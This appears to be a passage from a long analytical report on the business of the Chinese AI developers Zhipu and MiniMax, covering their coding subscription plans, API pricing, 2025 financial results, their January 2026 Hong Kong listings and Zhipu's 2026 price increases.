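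The judge let the case go ahead on 22 May 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported. The two defendants that had asked for a dismissal, a Shanghai company that does business as MiniMax and its Singapore affiliate Nanonoble, argued that American courts had no authority over them. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge disagreed because they had applied to register "MiniMax" as a trademark in the United States. The judge also found it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted" and that its advertising had encouraged users to infringe.

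At this stage a judge asks only whether the claims would succeed if the studios' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that MiniMax broke the law. But it is a setback for MiniMax, which had told investors the claims were without merit. The suit was still open on 31 August 2026, when Chat GPT Is Eating the World's regularly updated chart of such cases, *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), showed no settlement or dismissal.

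## Late 2025: cheap coding subscriptions and growing API revenue

Zhipu's cloud revenue had stopped growing by the first half of 2025, when it was RMB29.1 million ($4 million) and the business made a tiny gross loss. In the second half, revenue rose to RMB161.3 million ($23 million), with a gross margin of about 22%. Revenue growth at MiniMax's Open Platform also sped up, and its revenue in the last quarter was twice the average for the first three quarters. By then, both companies had released models built for writing software and were selling programmers coding plans, which are flat monthly subscriptions for using a model inside coding tools up to a limit.

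### Why coding became the product

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read, change and run a developer's files. It calls the model again after each step, and each call includes much of the code and conversation so far. In *Is the Z.ai Coding Plan a No-Brainer*, Pat (2025), a blogger who codes only occasionally, describes an agent called OpenCode repeatedly sending tens of thousands of tokens between one instruction and the next. Pat could easily use two million tokens this way, which would cost between $1.50 and $10 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. A developer using an agent was therefore a much better customer for a company selling cheap tokens than someone asking a chatbot questions.

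Code is also easier to check than most writing, because the developer can run it. Pat asked OpenCode, using Zhipu's GLM-4.6, to speed up a script that took nearly four minutes to build files for a computer mouse. The agent changed the script, ran it, checked for the expected files and tried again when something failed. The finished version took less than 45 seconds. A developer who can test the result has less reason to pay extra for a famous model.

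Switching also takes little effort. Coding tools usually connect to a model through a web address and a password-like key, and users can change both. Zhipu made its API compatible with the API format of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Deep News' *Zhipu Launches Special Migration Plan for Claude Users*, a Claude API customer could therefore move to GLM by replacing the address. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could keep the tool and run Zhipu's model in it.

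None of this would have helped Zhipu without a good enough model. It trained GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, on 22 trillion tokens, and devoted the last 7 trillion to code and reasoning, according to *Zhipu AI (Z.ai) releases open-weights GLM-4.5 models*. Willison (2025) noted that Zhipu ran its own coding tests through Claude Code, the tool many of its future customers already used. By November subscribers had GLM-4.6, which an online comment quoted by Pat rated about 80% as good as Claude Code. That is one user's impression, but at these prices a model that good would have satisfied many people.

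### The GLM Coding Plan

Zhipu launched its coding plan in the first days of September 2025. On 4 September, Anthropic tightened its rules against Chinese-controlled companies that were reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Zhipu published an offer for Claude users within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. New customers who switched got 20 million free tokens, and Zhipu advertised the plan at one-seventh of Claude's price with three times the usage.

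The plan had three tiers. The table shows their monthly prices for customers in China in January 2026, calculated by dividing by three the quarterly prices in *Claude Alternative Alert* (2026), from a subscriber's blog at gfish-home.pages.dev.

| | First purchase, per month | Renewal, per month | Prompts per five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM Lite | RMB18 ($2.50) | RMB40 ($5.60) | about 120 |
| GLM Pro | RMB90 ($12.60) | RMB200 ($28) | about 600 |
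| GLM Max | RMB180 ($25) | RMB400 ($56) | about 2,400 |
| Claude Pro | – | RMB145 ($20) | about 45 |

The widely quoted "$3 a month" was an introductory price for Lite, which normally cost $6 a month. It applied to the customer's first purchase, whatever period that covered. Baumann describes it as a first-month promotion in *zAI and Cline deliver frontier-level AI coding for just $3*, but Pat bought three months at that rate and could have bought a full year for $29, or about $2.40 a month. In China, the advertised price of RMB20 a month likewise rose to RMB40 on renewal.

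Zhipu's "one-seventh" claim therefore holds only for the first purchase. On renewal, Lite cost a bit more than a quarter of Claude Pro's price and allowed nearly three times as many prompts, though Pat points out that a stronger model may need fewer attempts to get a correct result. In *Z.ai Launches GLM Coding Plan, Making Top-Tier AI Development Accessible to All*, Zhipu promised subscribers to Max, its top plan, three times the usage of Anthropic's largest individual plan, which cost $200 a month.

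The subscription worked with more than 20 coding tools, including Claude Code, Cline, Cursor, OpenCode, Roo Code and Kilo Code. The Pro and Max tiers added image and video understanding and faster responses. During one weekend, Pat got a connection error every half-dozen prompts. Pat also found complaints on Reddit that the plan had become too slow to use, though some people replied that they had noticed only minor slowdowns.

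### What a flat fee pays for

With a flat fee, the provider bears the cost of any extra use, so Lite's economics depend on how many subscribers come anywhere near the limit. A rough calculation needs several assumptions:

- A light subscriber keeps up the pace of Pat's first week, 7 million tokens, and so uses about 30 million a month.
- A heavy subscriber uses all 120 prompts in one five-hour window on each of 22 working days, or 2,640 prompts a month.
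- Each prompt leads to 15 calls to the model. This is the low end of the range in Zhipu's *Plan Update Announcement* (2026), which describes a later version of the plan.
- Each call involves 40,000 tokens, of which 1% are output.
- Zhipu has already processed 90% of the input in an earlier call and stored the result, so the lower "cached" price applies to it.
- The API prices are those for long requests to GLM-4.7, the plan's main model in January 2026. jia.je's *Coding Plan*, a price list from November 2026, gives them as RMB0.8 per million tokens for cached input, RMB4 for other input and RMB16 for output. The calculation assumes Zhipu charged the same in January.

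On these assumptions, the average API price is RMB1.27 ($0.18) per million tokens.

| | Light subscriber | Heavy subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per month | 30 million | 1.6 billion |
| The same use at API prices | RMB38 ($5.30) | RMB2,010 ($280) |
| Price per million tokens at RMB40 a month | RMB1.33 ($0.19) | RMB0.025 ($0.004) |
| Price per million tokens at RMB20 a month | RMB0.67 ($0.09) | RMB0.013 ($0.002) |

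At the renewal price, the light subscriber pays about as much as an API customer would for the same tokens. The heavy subscriber pays a fiftieth of the API price, or a hundredth during the introductory period, and uses more tokens than the customer-service company in the earlier example.

The result for the light subscriber depends on caching. Without it, the API price would average RMB4.12 per million tokens and the light subscriber's monthly usage would be worth RMB124, making the subscription a bargain for almost anyone. The heavy subscriber's usage is worth far more than the fee with or without caching. Zhipu's own figures are consistent with this. In the *Plan Update Announcement*, it valued the monthly quota of its later plan at 15 to 30 times the subscription fee, even though that plan had a weekly cap and a lower five-hour limit.

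Some people use much more than a working day's worth of tokens. Someone who kept an agent busy in every five-hour window of a month could use more than 10 billion tokens on Lite. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its own subscribers because some were running Claude Code around the clock. One had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth on a $200 plan, according to the company's statement, which Willison quoted. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

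A provider can afford a few such customers if most people use little. Suppose inference costs Zhipu 78% of its API price, in line with its cloud margin in the second half of 2025. The light subscriber then costs about RMB30 a month to serve, so Zhipu makes a gross profit of RMB10 at the renewal price and loses RMB10 at the introductory price. It loses about RMB1,540 on the heavy subscriber, as much as it earns from around 150 light subscribers at the renewal price. Since the cloud margin rose after the plan came out, either very few subscribers used their full allowance or serving them cost far less than this estimate based on API prices.

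Zhipu's subscribers also paid more on average than the advertised price. By late 2025 the plan had 150,000 paying developers in 184 countries and annual recurring revenue of more than RMB100 million ($14 million), according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That is about RMB56 a month each, nearly three times the advertised RMB20. A fair number of subscribers must have chosen Pro or Max, unless the revenue figure includes other products. Parameter attributes the same RMB100 million more loosely to Zhipu's AI development tools.

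### MiniMax M2

MiniMax released M2, a model for coding and agents, in late October 2025 and published its weights. It priced the API at $0.30 (RMB2.1) per million input tokens and $1.20 (RMB8.4) per million output tokens, and advertised this as 8% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at nearly twice the speed. The 8% figure is correct for output, which cost $15 on Claude, but Claw Times calculated that M2's input price was 10% of Claude's $3. MiniMax initially offered the API for free and extended the free period to 7 November.

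M2 came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in quality, scoring 61 against 63 on an index of ten tests run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. But it was wordy, and used 120 million tokens to finish the tests. Customers pay for every token, so if M2 needed twice as many as Claude for a given job, its output would cost 16% as much as Claude's instead of 8%, which is still far less.

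M2, MiniMax's new leading text model, cost 50% more for input and 9% more for output than MiniMax-Text-01, the company's flagship of January 2025. MiniMax could still advertise a discount of around 90% because it was now comparing its prices with an American company's.

MiniMax's coding plan, which was running by December 2025, wasn't the cheapest available either. VibeCodeHQ's *MiniMax M2.5 Just Dropped* gives the price of its lowest tier as $10 a month in early 2026, and MiniMax's published limits for its larger tiers imply that this one allowed about 100 prompts every five hours. Zhipu's Lite tier had offered slightly more prompts for $6.

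### The results for the second half

Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives figures for the whole year. Subtracting the first-half figures from these gives the figures for the second half.

| Zhipu | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | RMB29.1 million | RMB161.3 million | RMB190.4 million |
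| On-premise revenue | RMB161.8 million | RMB372.2 million | RMB534.0 million |
| Cloud share of revenue | 15.2% | 30.2% | 26.3% |
| Cloud gross margin | −0.4% | 22.4% | 18.9% |
| On-premise gross margin | 59.1% | 44.4% | 48.8% |

Cloud revenue was more than five times its level in the second half of 2024, so the end-of-year surge in on-premise deliveries cannot explain the change. On-premise revenue grew by 57% over the same period.

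The Coding Plan can account for only part of the cloud growth. Even if it had earned revenue at a rate of RMB100 million a year from its first day, it would have brought in RMB33 million by the end of December, a fifth of the half-year's cloud revenue. Zhipu later reported more than 242,000 paying developers. If all of them had subscribed from the start and paid RMB56 a month, the plan would have brought in RMB54 million, a third of that cloud revenue. The rest must have come from ordinary API customers and other cloud services. Some of those customers were presumably using GLM for coding too, and the subscription may have introduced them to it.

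Zhipu credits the better cloud margin to more efficient inference, economies of scale and price increases. Its move to a mixture-of-experts design with GLM-4.5 probably helped. The reported margin may be too high if Zhipu booked the computing power used for new customers' free tokens as a marketing expense.

The on-premise margin fell from 59.1% in the first half to 44.4% in the second. Zhipu says it put more resources into meeting customers' needs and calls the decline temporary. Most of the decline came from general-purpose models for companies, whose margin dropped from 69.6% in 2024 to 47.0% in 2025, while the margin on agents rose slightly, to 52.3%. Free models such as DeepSeek's R1 could have caused this pattern by weakening Zhipu's bargaining position, but Zhipu's explanation fits equally well, because installing models for a wider variety of customers takes more work.

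Agents also supplied most of the growth in on-premise revenue, with their contribution rising from RMB13.7 million in the first half to about RMB152 million in the second. Zhipu was therefore still expanding its on-premise business as API sales grew rapidly. Zhang Peng reportedly wanted APIs to bring in half of the company's revenue. Cloud sales in the second half would have had to be 2.3 times as large to match on-premise revenue.

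Zhipu's full-year revenue rose by 132% to RMB724.3 million ($101 million), but its overall gross margin fell from 56.3% to 41.0%, partly because the lower-margin cloud business grew so fast. The adjusted net loss was RMB3.18 billion ($445 million), about 88 times the cloud segment's gross profit of RMB36.0 million.

MiniMax's revenue rose by 159% to $79.0 million, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025*. Subtracting the first nine months gives its fourth quarter.

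| MiniMax, $ million | Fourth quarter 2024 | Average quarter, Jan–Sep 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native products | 8.2 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 2.8 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| Total | 11.0 | 17.8 | 25.6 |
| Platform share of revenue | 25% | 29% | 41% |

The apps were still the larger business, but the Open Platform provided most of the growth. Gross profit for the quarter was about $7.6 million, a margin of 30%, up from 23% in the first nine months. Mainland China's share of revenue stayed at 27%. MiniMax's adjusted net loss for the year barely grew, from $244.2 million to $250.9 million, because the company had cut promotion.

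M2's use on OpenRouter was too small to explain most of the platform's revenue for the quarter. M2 was the first Chinese model to pass 50 billion tokens a day there. At list prices, with 1% of the tokens as output and no discount for cached input, that would bring in about $15,500 a day. If use had stayed at that level from the end of the free period to 31 December, it would have brought in about $850,000, less than a tenth of the platform's revenue. MiniMax may not have received all of that, since other companies could host the model. M2 had other sales channels, and the coding plan also earned money, but the new speech and video models MiniMax released in October may also have contributed. MiniMax attributes the platform's growth over the year mainly to more paying customers.

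### Were the subscriptions a response to the price collapse?

On the day Zhipu listed, its chairman, Liu Debing, told Bloomberg TV that China's "hyper-competition has already pushed prices down", in remarks carried by CGTN. Liu expected customers abroad to see a clear advantage in paying one-seventh of rivals' prices, and predicted that American companies would have to compete on price too. His remarks suggest that Zhipu had adapted to low prices in China and was now offering them abroad.

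The timing suggests that the 2024 price cuts were not the immediate cause of Zhipu's coding subscription. Zhipu started it sixteen months after DeepSeek's cuts, but within about six weeks of releasing GLM-4.5. MiniMax followed with its own coding model the same autumn. A flat fee was also an odd way to escape falling token prices, because it gave heavy users an even lower price per token than the API did.

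Zhipu's effort to win overseas developers explains more of the plan's low price. Zhipu sold the plan in 184 countries, priced it in dollars as well as yuan and compared it with Claude in its advertising. The Express Tribune, reporting on a September 2025 interview with Zhang Peng, described the plan as part of an effort to earn more directly from consumers, and Zhang said overseas revenue was beginning to gain traction. In *China's Open-Source Models Challenge Anthropic in AI Coding*, Osawa described several Chinese companies taking the same approach, offering their models as cheaper alternatives to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese customers mattered too, but Anthropic's restrictions gave Zhipu an opportunity to win them that was unrelated to DeepSeek.

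The price collapse probably affected the companies' prices more than their choice of products. In China, developers could compare GLM with DeepSeek and several other cheap models, so Zhipu had little room to raise prices. Developers paying $20 or $200 a month for Claude were used to much higher prices. Charging $6 therefore gave them a discount and let Zhipu earn something from a cloud business that had just made a gross loss. The risk was that subscribers could easily leave, and most had not yet had to renew at full price when Zhipu ended its first-purchase discounts and raised its prices in February 2026.

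## The January 2026 listings: what the filings showed and what investors paid

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax's followed on 9 January. Neither company had published its full-year results for 2025, so investors had to judge Zhipu on accounts that ended in June, before its cloud business began growing again, and MiniMax on accounts that ended in September.

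| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price per share | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Money raised | HK$4.35 billion ($560 million) | HK$4.8 billion ($619 million) |
| Value of the company at the offer price | HK$51.2 billion ($6.6 billion) | about HK$51 billion ($6.5 billion) |
| Rise on the first day | about 13% | 109% |
| Value at the first day's close | about HK$58 billion ($7.4 billion) | about HK$107 billion ($13.7 billion) |

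Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised the banks, gives Zhipu's terms in *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026). Zhipu's first-day rise comes from Particle.news' *Zhipu’s Hong Kong Debut Raises HK$4.35 Billion*. MiniMax had planned to sell 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each. It enlarged the offering and charged the top price, according to Yu in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*. The closing values are calculated from the first-day rises.

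Neither company could meet the Hong Kong exchange's ordinary listing tests, which require either past profits or a high market value combined with substantial revenue. Both used Chapter 18C of the listing rules, which allows "specialist technology" companies to list while still losing money. Chapter 18C sets a lower revenue threshold of HK$250 million in the latest financial year, and a company below it can still list as "pre-commercial". MiniMax listed as pre-commercial because its 2024 revenue, about HK$238 million, fell just short. It told investors that it expected to pass the threshold in 2025, and it did so easily.

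### How much the companies lost

The title of China Innovation Watch's article puts the two companies' losses at $10 for every $1 in revenue. That figure is close to the ratio for their total losses, but a large part of those losses was non-cash.

MiniMax had raised funds by selling preferred shares, which it recorded as debt and revalued as the company's estimated worth changed. A higher valuation therefore increased its reported loss. For example, if investors held preferred shares worth $100 million and the company's valuation rose by 20%, MiniMax would owe them $120 million on paper and book a $20 million loss, though no cash had left the company. The debt disappeared at the listing, when the preferred shares became ordinary shares.

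Zhipu booked a similar cost for its investors' right to make it buy back their shares. It based that cost on the present value of the repayment rather than the company's rising value, so the cost was a smaller share of its total loss. Adjusted net loss leaves out these items, along with share-based pay and listing costs.

| | Zhipu, first half 2025 (RMB million) | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 ($ million) |
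|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2,357.9 | 512.0 |
| Less: change in value of investors' shares or rights | 429.3 | 313.5 |
| Less: share-based pay | 158.9 | 8.6 |
| Less: listing costs (calculated) | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752.0 | 186.3 |
| Revenue | 190.9 | 53.4 |
| Total loss per 1 of revenue | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted net loss per 1 of revenue | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Cash used in operations per 1 of revenue | 7.0 | 3.9 |

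The $10 figure is therefore nearly three times too high for MiniMax, if it means money the business actually lost. It is closer for Zhipu, which reports a "cash burn" of RMB327.3 million a month for the half-year, or RMB10.3 for every RMB1 of revenue, but this includes money put into investment products that Zhipu still owned.

MiniMax's ratio of 3.5 slightly understates its losses relative to revenue, because the company made $28.3 million in interest and investment gains, largely on money it had raised and not yet spent. Without that income, the ratio would be 4.0. Zhipu's ratio of 9.2 overstates its losses relative to revenue, because customers accept most of its on-premise systems in the second half of the year. Over the twelve months to June 2025, Zhipu's adjusted loss was RMB7.0 for every RMB1 of revenue.

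Calendar years give the fairest comparison of the two companies. In 2024, adjusted losses were 7.9 times revenue at Zhipu and 8.0 times at MiniMax. In 2025, while API prices in China remained low, the ratios fell to 4.4 at Zhipu and 3.2 at MiniMax.

MiniMax's total loss for 2025 is a poor measure of its business because most of it came from revaluing the preferred shares. taibo.cn, a small Chinese news site, puts the loss at $1.87 billion, including $1.59 billion from the revaluation. The total loss was almost $24 for every dollar of revenue, in a year when MiniMax's adjusted loss barely changed and its revenue more than doubled.

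### How much of the losses API prices can explain

The 92% fall in prices added at most RMB334.7 million to Zhipu's loss in the first half of 2025. Without the fall, Zhipu would have charged 12.5 times as much for each token (1 ÷ 0.08). With the same use, its cloud revenue for the half-year would have been RMB363.8 million ($51 million) instead of RMB29.1 million. The cost of serving customers would not have changed, so all the extra revenue would have gone towards reducing the loss.

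The extra revenue equals 14% of Zhipu's total loss and 19% of its adjusted loss. Zhipu would still have had an adjusted loss of about RMB1.4 billion, because it spent RMB1,594.7 million on research and development, mostly on computing power. The extra revenue would have covered about five and a half weeks of that spending.

The true effect must have been smaller, because customers would have used much less at the old prices. Zhipu's models processed 23 times as many tokens a day in June 2025 as in December 2024, and few customers would have paid 12.5 times the price for the extra use. The table shows what would have happened if only part of the use had remained, assuming the cost of serving customers fell in line with use.

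| Share of actual use remaining at the old prices | Cloud revenue | Reduction in loss | Share of adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | RMB364 million | RMB335 million | 19% |
| 50% | RMB182 million | RMB167 million | 10% |
| 25% | RMB91 million | RMB84 million | 5% |
| 8% | RMB29 million | RMB27 million | 1.5% |

Even the middle rows are probably too high. The top row would give the cloud business a gross margin of 92%, compared with 28.6% in the first half of 2024, most of which came before the price cuts. Inference had since become much cheaper, and competitors would have forced Zhipu to pass on some of the saving even if DeepSeek had never existed. If prices had been just high enough to keep the margin at 28.6%, the adjusted loss would have been less than 1% smaller.

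Low API prices may also have reduced Zhipu's profit from on-premise installations, where its margin was 3.5 percentage points lower than a year earlier. If the whole drop came from customers using those prices to bargain, which is unlikely, it cost Zhipu about another RMB15 million.

The same upper limit looks much larger for MiniMax. Multiplying its platform revenue by 12.5 would add $177 million, equal to 95% of its adjusted loss for the nine months. But not all of that revenue depended on text prices, and the output price of MiniMax's flagship text model had fallen by 74%, not 92%. Reversing a 74% price cut on everything the platform sold would add $44 million, or 24% of the adjusted loss, if the higher prices didn't reduce use. Keeping the platform's 2023 gross margin would have added only $3.5 million, or 2%.

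Low API prices therefore probably account for a few percent of either company's losses. Training was much more expensive. MiniMax spent $142.4 million on cloud computing for training in those nine months, 79% of its research budget and more than 2.5 times its revenue.

### Cash and the need for more

Neither company was about to run out of money when it listed. Both told investors how much money they had available in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, and how quickly they expected to spend it.

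| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Funds available | RMB8.94 billion ($1.25 billion), October 2025 | $1.05 billion, September 2025 |
| Assumed spending per month | RMB327 million ($46 million) | $27.9 million |
| Months of funding without the listing | 27 | 37 |
| Months of funding with the money raised | 39 | about 59 |

These periods assume level spending, which was optimistic. Zhipu's monthly spending in the first half of 2025 was already 68% higher than its 2024 average. MiniMax spent an average of $23.5 million a month up to September 2025 but expected to average $27.9 million over the full year, which would have required spending about $41 million a month in the last quarter. At that rate, its existing funds would have lasted 25 months.

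Both companies planned to spend most of the money they raised on research. Zhipu set aside 70% for developing its general-purpose models and 10% each for its platform, for partnerships and investments, and for working capital. The research share, about HK$2.9 billion ($375 million), would cover roughly ten months of research at its early 2025 rate of spending. MiniMax planned to spend about 90% on research and development, including work on its apps, over five years, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*.

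Both companies soon sought more money. MiniMax began preparing for a second listing, in mainland China, at the end of May 2026, and Zhipu was pursuing one too. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) links the plans to the rising cost of computing power, model training and expansion abroad. In July, Zhipu set out to raise about $4 billion by selling new shares in Hong Kong (The Standard, *China’s Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*, 2026). That was seven times what it had raised in January, for about half as many shares. The highest estimate of what the price collapse cost Zhipu, RMB335 million ($47 million) in half a year, is small compared with these sums.

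### How the companies described price competition to investors

Zhipu and MiniMax each say little about a price war in their main risks, although it would be an obvious one to include and companies selling shares have to list what could go wrong.

MiniMax warns in general terms that competitors with more money, technology and data could make it harder to "maintain pricing power, and achieve sustainable profitability", and that its pricing power could also shrink if its models fall behind. It does not mention DeepSeek or the 2024 price cuts in this passage. In describing its path to profit, MiniMax treats lower prices as a goal, listing more affordable technology as one of its five priorities.

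The only prices Zhipu mentions in its summary of major risks are those it pays for computing power. It says separately that it may not be able to compete effectively. Its summary of how model developers compete lists technical ability, flexible business models, partnerships and talent, but not price. This is odd, because elsewhere in the same document Zhipu blamed falling API prices for its shrinking cloud margin.

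The omission is only weak evidence of what Zhipu's managers believed, because lawyers draft such lists and a summary cannot include everything. But it makes sense given the accounts, because cloud services brought in 15% of Zhipu's revenue, while a rise in the price of computing power would have affected its largest expense.

Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, was much more direct on the day of the listing, predicting that American companies would also have to compete on price. Some American companies cut prices later in 2026.

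Liu presented the prediction as good news for Zhipu, but a price war abroad could also have hurt the company. If American companies halved their prices, Zhipu's would go from the advertised one-seventh of theirs to two-sevenths, and Zhipu would have to halve its own prices to restore the discount. That would lower its cloud business's gross margin from the 22.4% earned in the second half of 2025 to about minus 55% until inference became cheaper. A price war could also have hurt MiniMax, which earned most of its revenue outside China, although subscribers to a companion app would be less likely to notice American price cuts.

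### Why the market paid more for MiniMax

The offer prices valued the two companies almost equally, which was reasonable given their revenue. Each had revenue of about $64 million in the latest twelve months for which investors had accounts, so the offer prices valued each at roughly 100 times its annual revenue. But Zhipu's gross profit over its twelve months was about $35 million, more than twice MiniMax's $16 million. The valuations diverged only when MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading.

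One possible reason is the growth of MiniMax's consumer business. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, the number of people paying for its apps rose from 489,100 to 1.77 million, and its total revenue rose by 175%. Zhipu's latest figures were weaker. It expected revenue for the third quarter of 2025 to be at least 60% higher than a year earlier, and its models processed 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November, slightly fewer than in June.

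Investors who bought MiniMax shares for its apps were paying mostly for what the apps might earn later. At the first day's close, the company was worth about $500 for each of its 27.6 million monthly app users. The apps were earning less than $2 a year per user, and the Open Platform still supplied most of the gross profit.

MiniMax's overseas sales could also justify a higher price. It earned 73% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, while Zhipu earned 12% of its on-premise revenue from customers abroad in the first half. Investors could therefore imagine MiniMax growing in a much larger market. Its consultants estimated worldwide sales of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, at $10.7 billion in 2024. Zhipu's consultants estimated the Chinese market for language models at RMB5.3 billion ($740 million). MiniMax had 0.3%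 of its market and Zhipu had 6.6% of its own, so optimistic investors could see more room for MiniMax to grow.

US restrictions are a third possible explanation. Zhipu, unlike MiniMax, was on the US Entity List. The list does not restrict Zhipu's sales, but being on it could worry foreign customers and investors. Zhipu also excluded American investors from its January offering, while MiniMax could sell to large American institutions, though they would probably have to notify the US Treasury. MiniMax therefore had more potential buyers.

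The first-day jump may reflect the offering as much as the business. Retail investors applied for 1,848 times the MiniMax shares available to them, according to Caixin's *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026), compared with 1,159 times for Zhipu. These figures exaggerate demand, because people who expect to receive only a few shares ask for many more than they want. Still, MiniMax sold less than a tenth of the company, so a fairly small number of disappointed applicants could push the price up quickly. Zhipu sold a similarly small stake but had less unmet demand.

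Fear of the API price war does not explain the gap well. The platform business made up 29% of MiniMax's revenue, while cloud services made up 15% of Zhipu's, so by this rough measure MiniMax was more exposed. Zhipu's on-premise contracts had far better margins than MiniMax's apps and offered similar protection from falling prices, although an investor who accepted the common account might have looked to the apps for that protection.

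First-day prices are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the market's preference for MiniMax may have had little to do with lasting differences between the companies. Wu and Singh's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* reports that Zhipu's shares later rose to more than ten times their offer price, which valued the company at $83 billion. Zhipu was still on the Entity List when it sold new shares in July 2026, at no less than HK$1,588 each, but this time large American institutions could buy them, according to Zhipu AI's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*.

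## January to August 2026: Zhipu raises prices and API sales become its main business

On 12 February 2026, five weeks after its shares began trading, Zhipu raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30%, citing a rapid increase in users. The rise took effect immediately but did not apply to existing subscribers, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. By the end of August, Zhipu's average API price was about 101% higher than at the start of the year. The cloud business, which had made a small gross loss in the first half of 2025, supplied 86.5% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026.

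### What Zhipu charged

Zhipu released GLM-5, a new flagship model, in the same week as the February price increase. For customers outside China, the price of coding subscriptions rose by 30% to 60% and API fees rose by 67% to 100%, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China’s LLM Price Jump* (2026), which took the figures from a Chinese news site.

Zhipu charged more for each new flagship model, but does not seem to have raised the API prices of the models it was already selling. Its dollar price list from the spring, *Pricing*, shows the same price for GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7. MiniMax had similarly lowered its prices in 2024 by replacing its models. The last column of the table shows the average price for a coding agent, assuming as before that 1% of the tokens are output and 90% of the input is cached.

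| Flagship | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Average for a coding agent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, on sale in January 2026 | $0.60 | $0.11 | $2.20 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5, February | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.1, April | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $0.41 |
| GLM-5.2, June | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $0.41 |

A developer who moved from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.2 paid 131% more for the same mix of tokens, based on the GLM-5.2 prices listed by the reseller LLM Gateway in *GLM-5.2*. Zhipu's average increase was smaller, at 101%, possibly because some customers stayed on older models.

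AlgeriaTech describes the April change as a rise of 8% to 17%. That is the price difference between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5-Turbo, a variant that cost $1.20 for input and $4.00 for output. GLM-5.1 cost 30% to 40% more than GLM-5 itself.

These increases reversed only a small part of the price collapse. GLM-5.2 cost about RMB10 per million input tokens and RMB30 per million output tokens, while GLM-4 had cost RMB100 per million for both in May 2024. Zhipu's models were also still much cheaper than those of its American competitors. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost five times as much as GLM-5 for input and nearly eight times as much for output, but adds that GLM-5 was expensive for a Chinese model.

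The coding plan lost most of its price advantage abroad. Lite, the cheapest tier, had normally cost $6 a month, or $3 for new customers. The $3 offer ended around 11 February, according to *Is the GLM Coding Plan Lite still available for $9 per quarter* (PG, 2026). The software company remio says that Lite then cost about $10 a month until Zhipu raised the price to $18 on 11 April. Zhipu had advertised the plan at one-seventh of Claude's price in September 2025, but by April Lite cost 90% as much as Claude Pro, which was $20 a month. PG estimates that Lite still allowed about three times as much use as Claude Pro.

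In China, the increase mostly affected new customers, because the main change was the end of the first-purchase discount. Until 30 July, people on quarterly plans paid the equivalent of RMB44.1 ($6.60) a month for Lite, RMB134.1 ($20) for Pro and RMB422.1 ($63) for Max, according to Zhipu's Chinese notice about the plan. These prices were 49% to 145% above January's first-purchase prices. Compared with January's renewal prices, Lite cost 10% more, Max 6% more and Pro a third less.

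Zhipu also tightened subscribers' usage limits. The old Lite plan allowed about 120 prompts every five hours, with no weekly limit. The version on sale until July allowed about 80 every five hours and no more than 400 a week. The heavy subscriber in the earlier example, who sent 2,640 prompts a month, would have paid about 0.2 US cents per prompt on the old overseas plan. Under the new limits, the same person could send only about 1,730 a month, at about 1 cent each. The subscription fee had tripled, but this subscriber's price per prompt had risen more than fourfold.

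According to the *Plan Update Announcement*, GLM-5.2 prompts counted three times against the allowance on weekday afternoons, when demand was highest. From 30 July, Zhipu sold new customers a plan that deducted credits based on the number of tokens used. This moved the subscription closer to ordinary API billing and reduced the risk that a few heavy users would cost Zhipu far more than they paid.

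### Why customers paid more

In 2024, a provider that cut its prices could hope to fill idle chips with new customers. By February 2026 Zhipu had no idle chips, so a lower price would only have attracted demand it could not serve. When customers want ten times as many tokens as a provider can supply, the provider can raise its price, lose some of those customers, and still sell everything it produces.

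Demand at Zhipu rose tenfold after it released GLM-5, and its spare computing capacity ran out within about a week, according to 吕 (2026) in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*, an account of a September call with investors. Zhipu stopped normal sales of the coding plan and for a time offered only 500 places a day, according to Wallstreetcn's report on the same call, *智谱分析师交流会* (2026). It fully reopened sales at the end of July, after raising $4 billion, and sales of the plan then rose more than fifteenfold.

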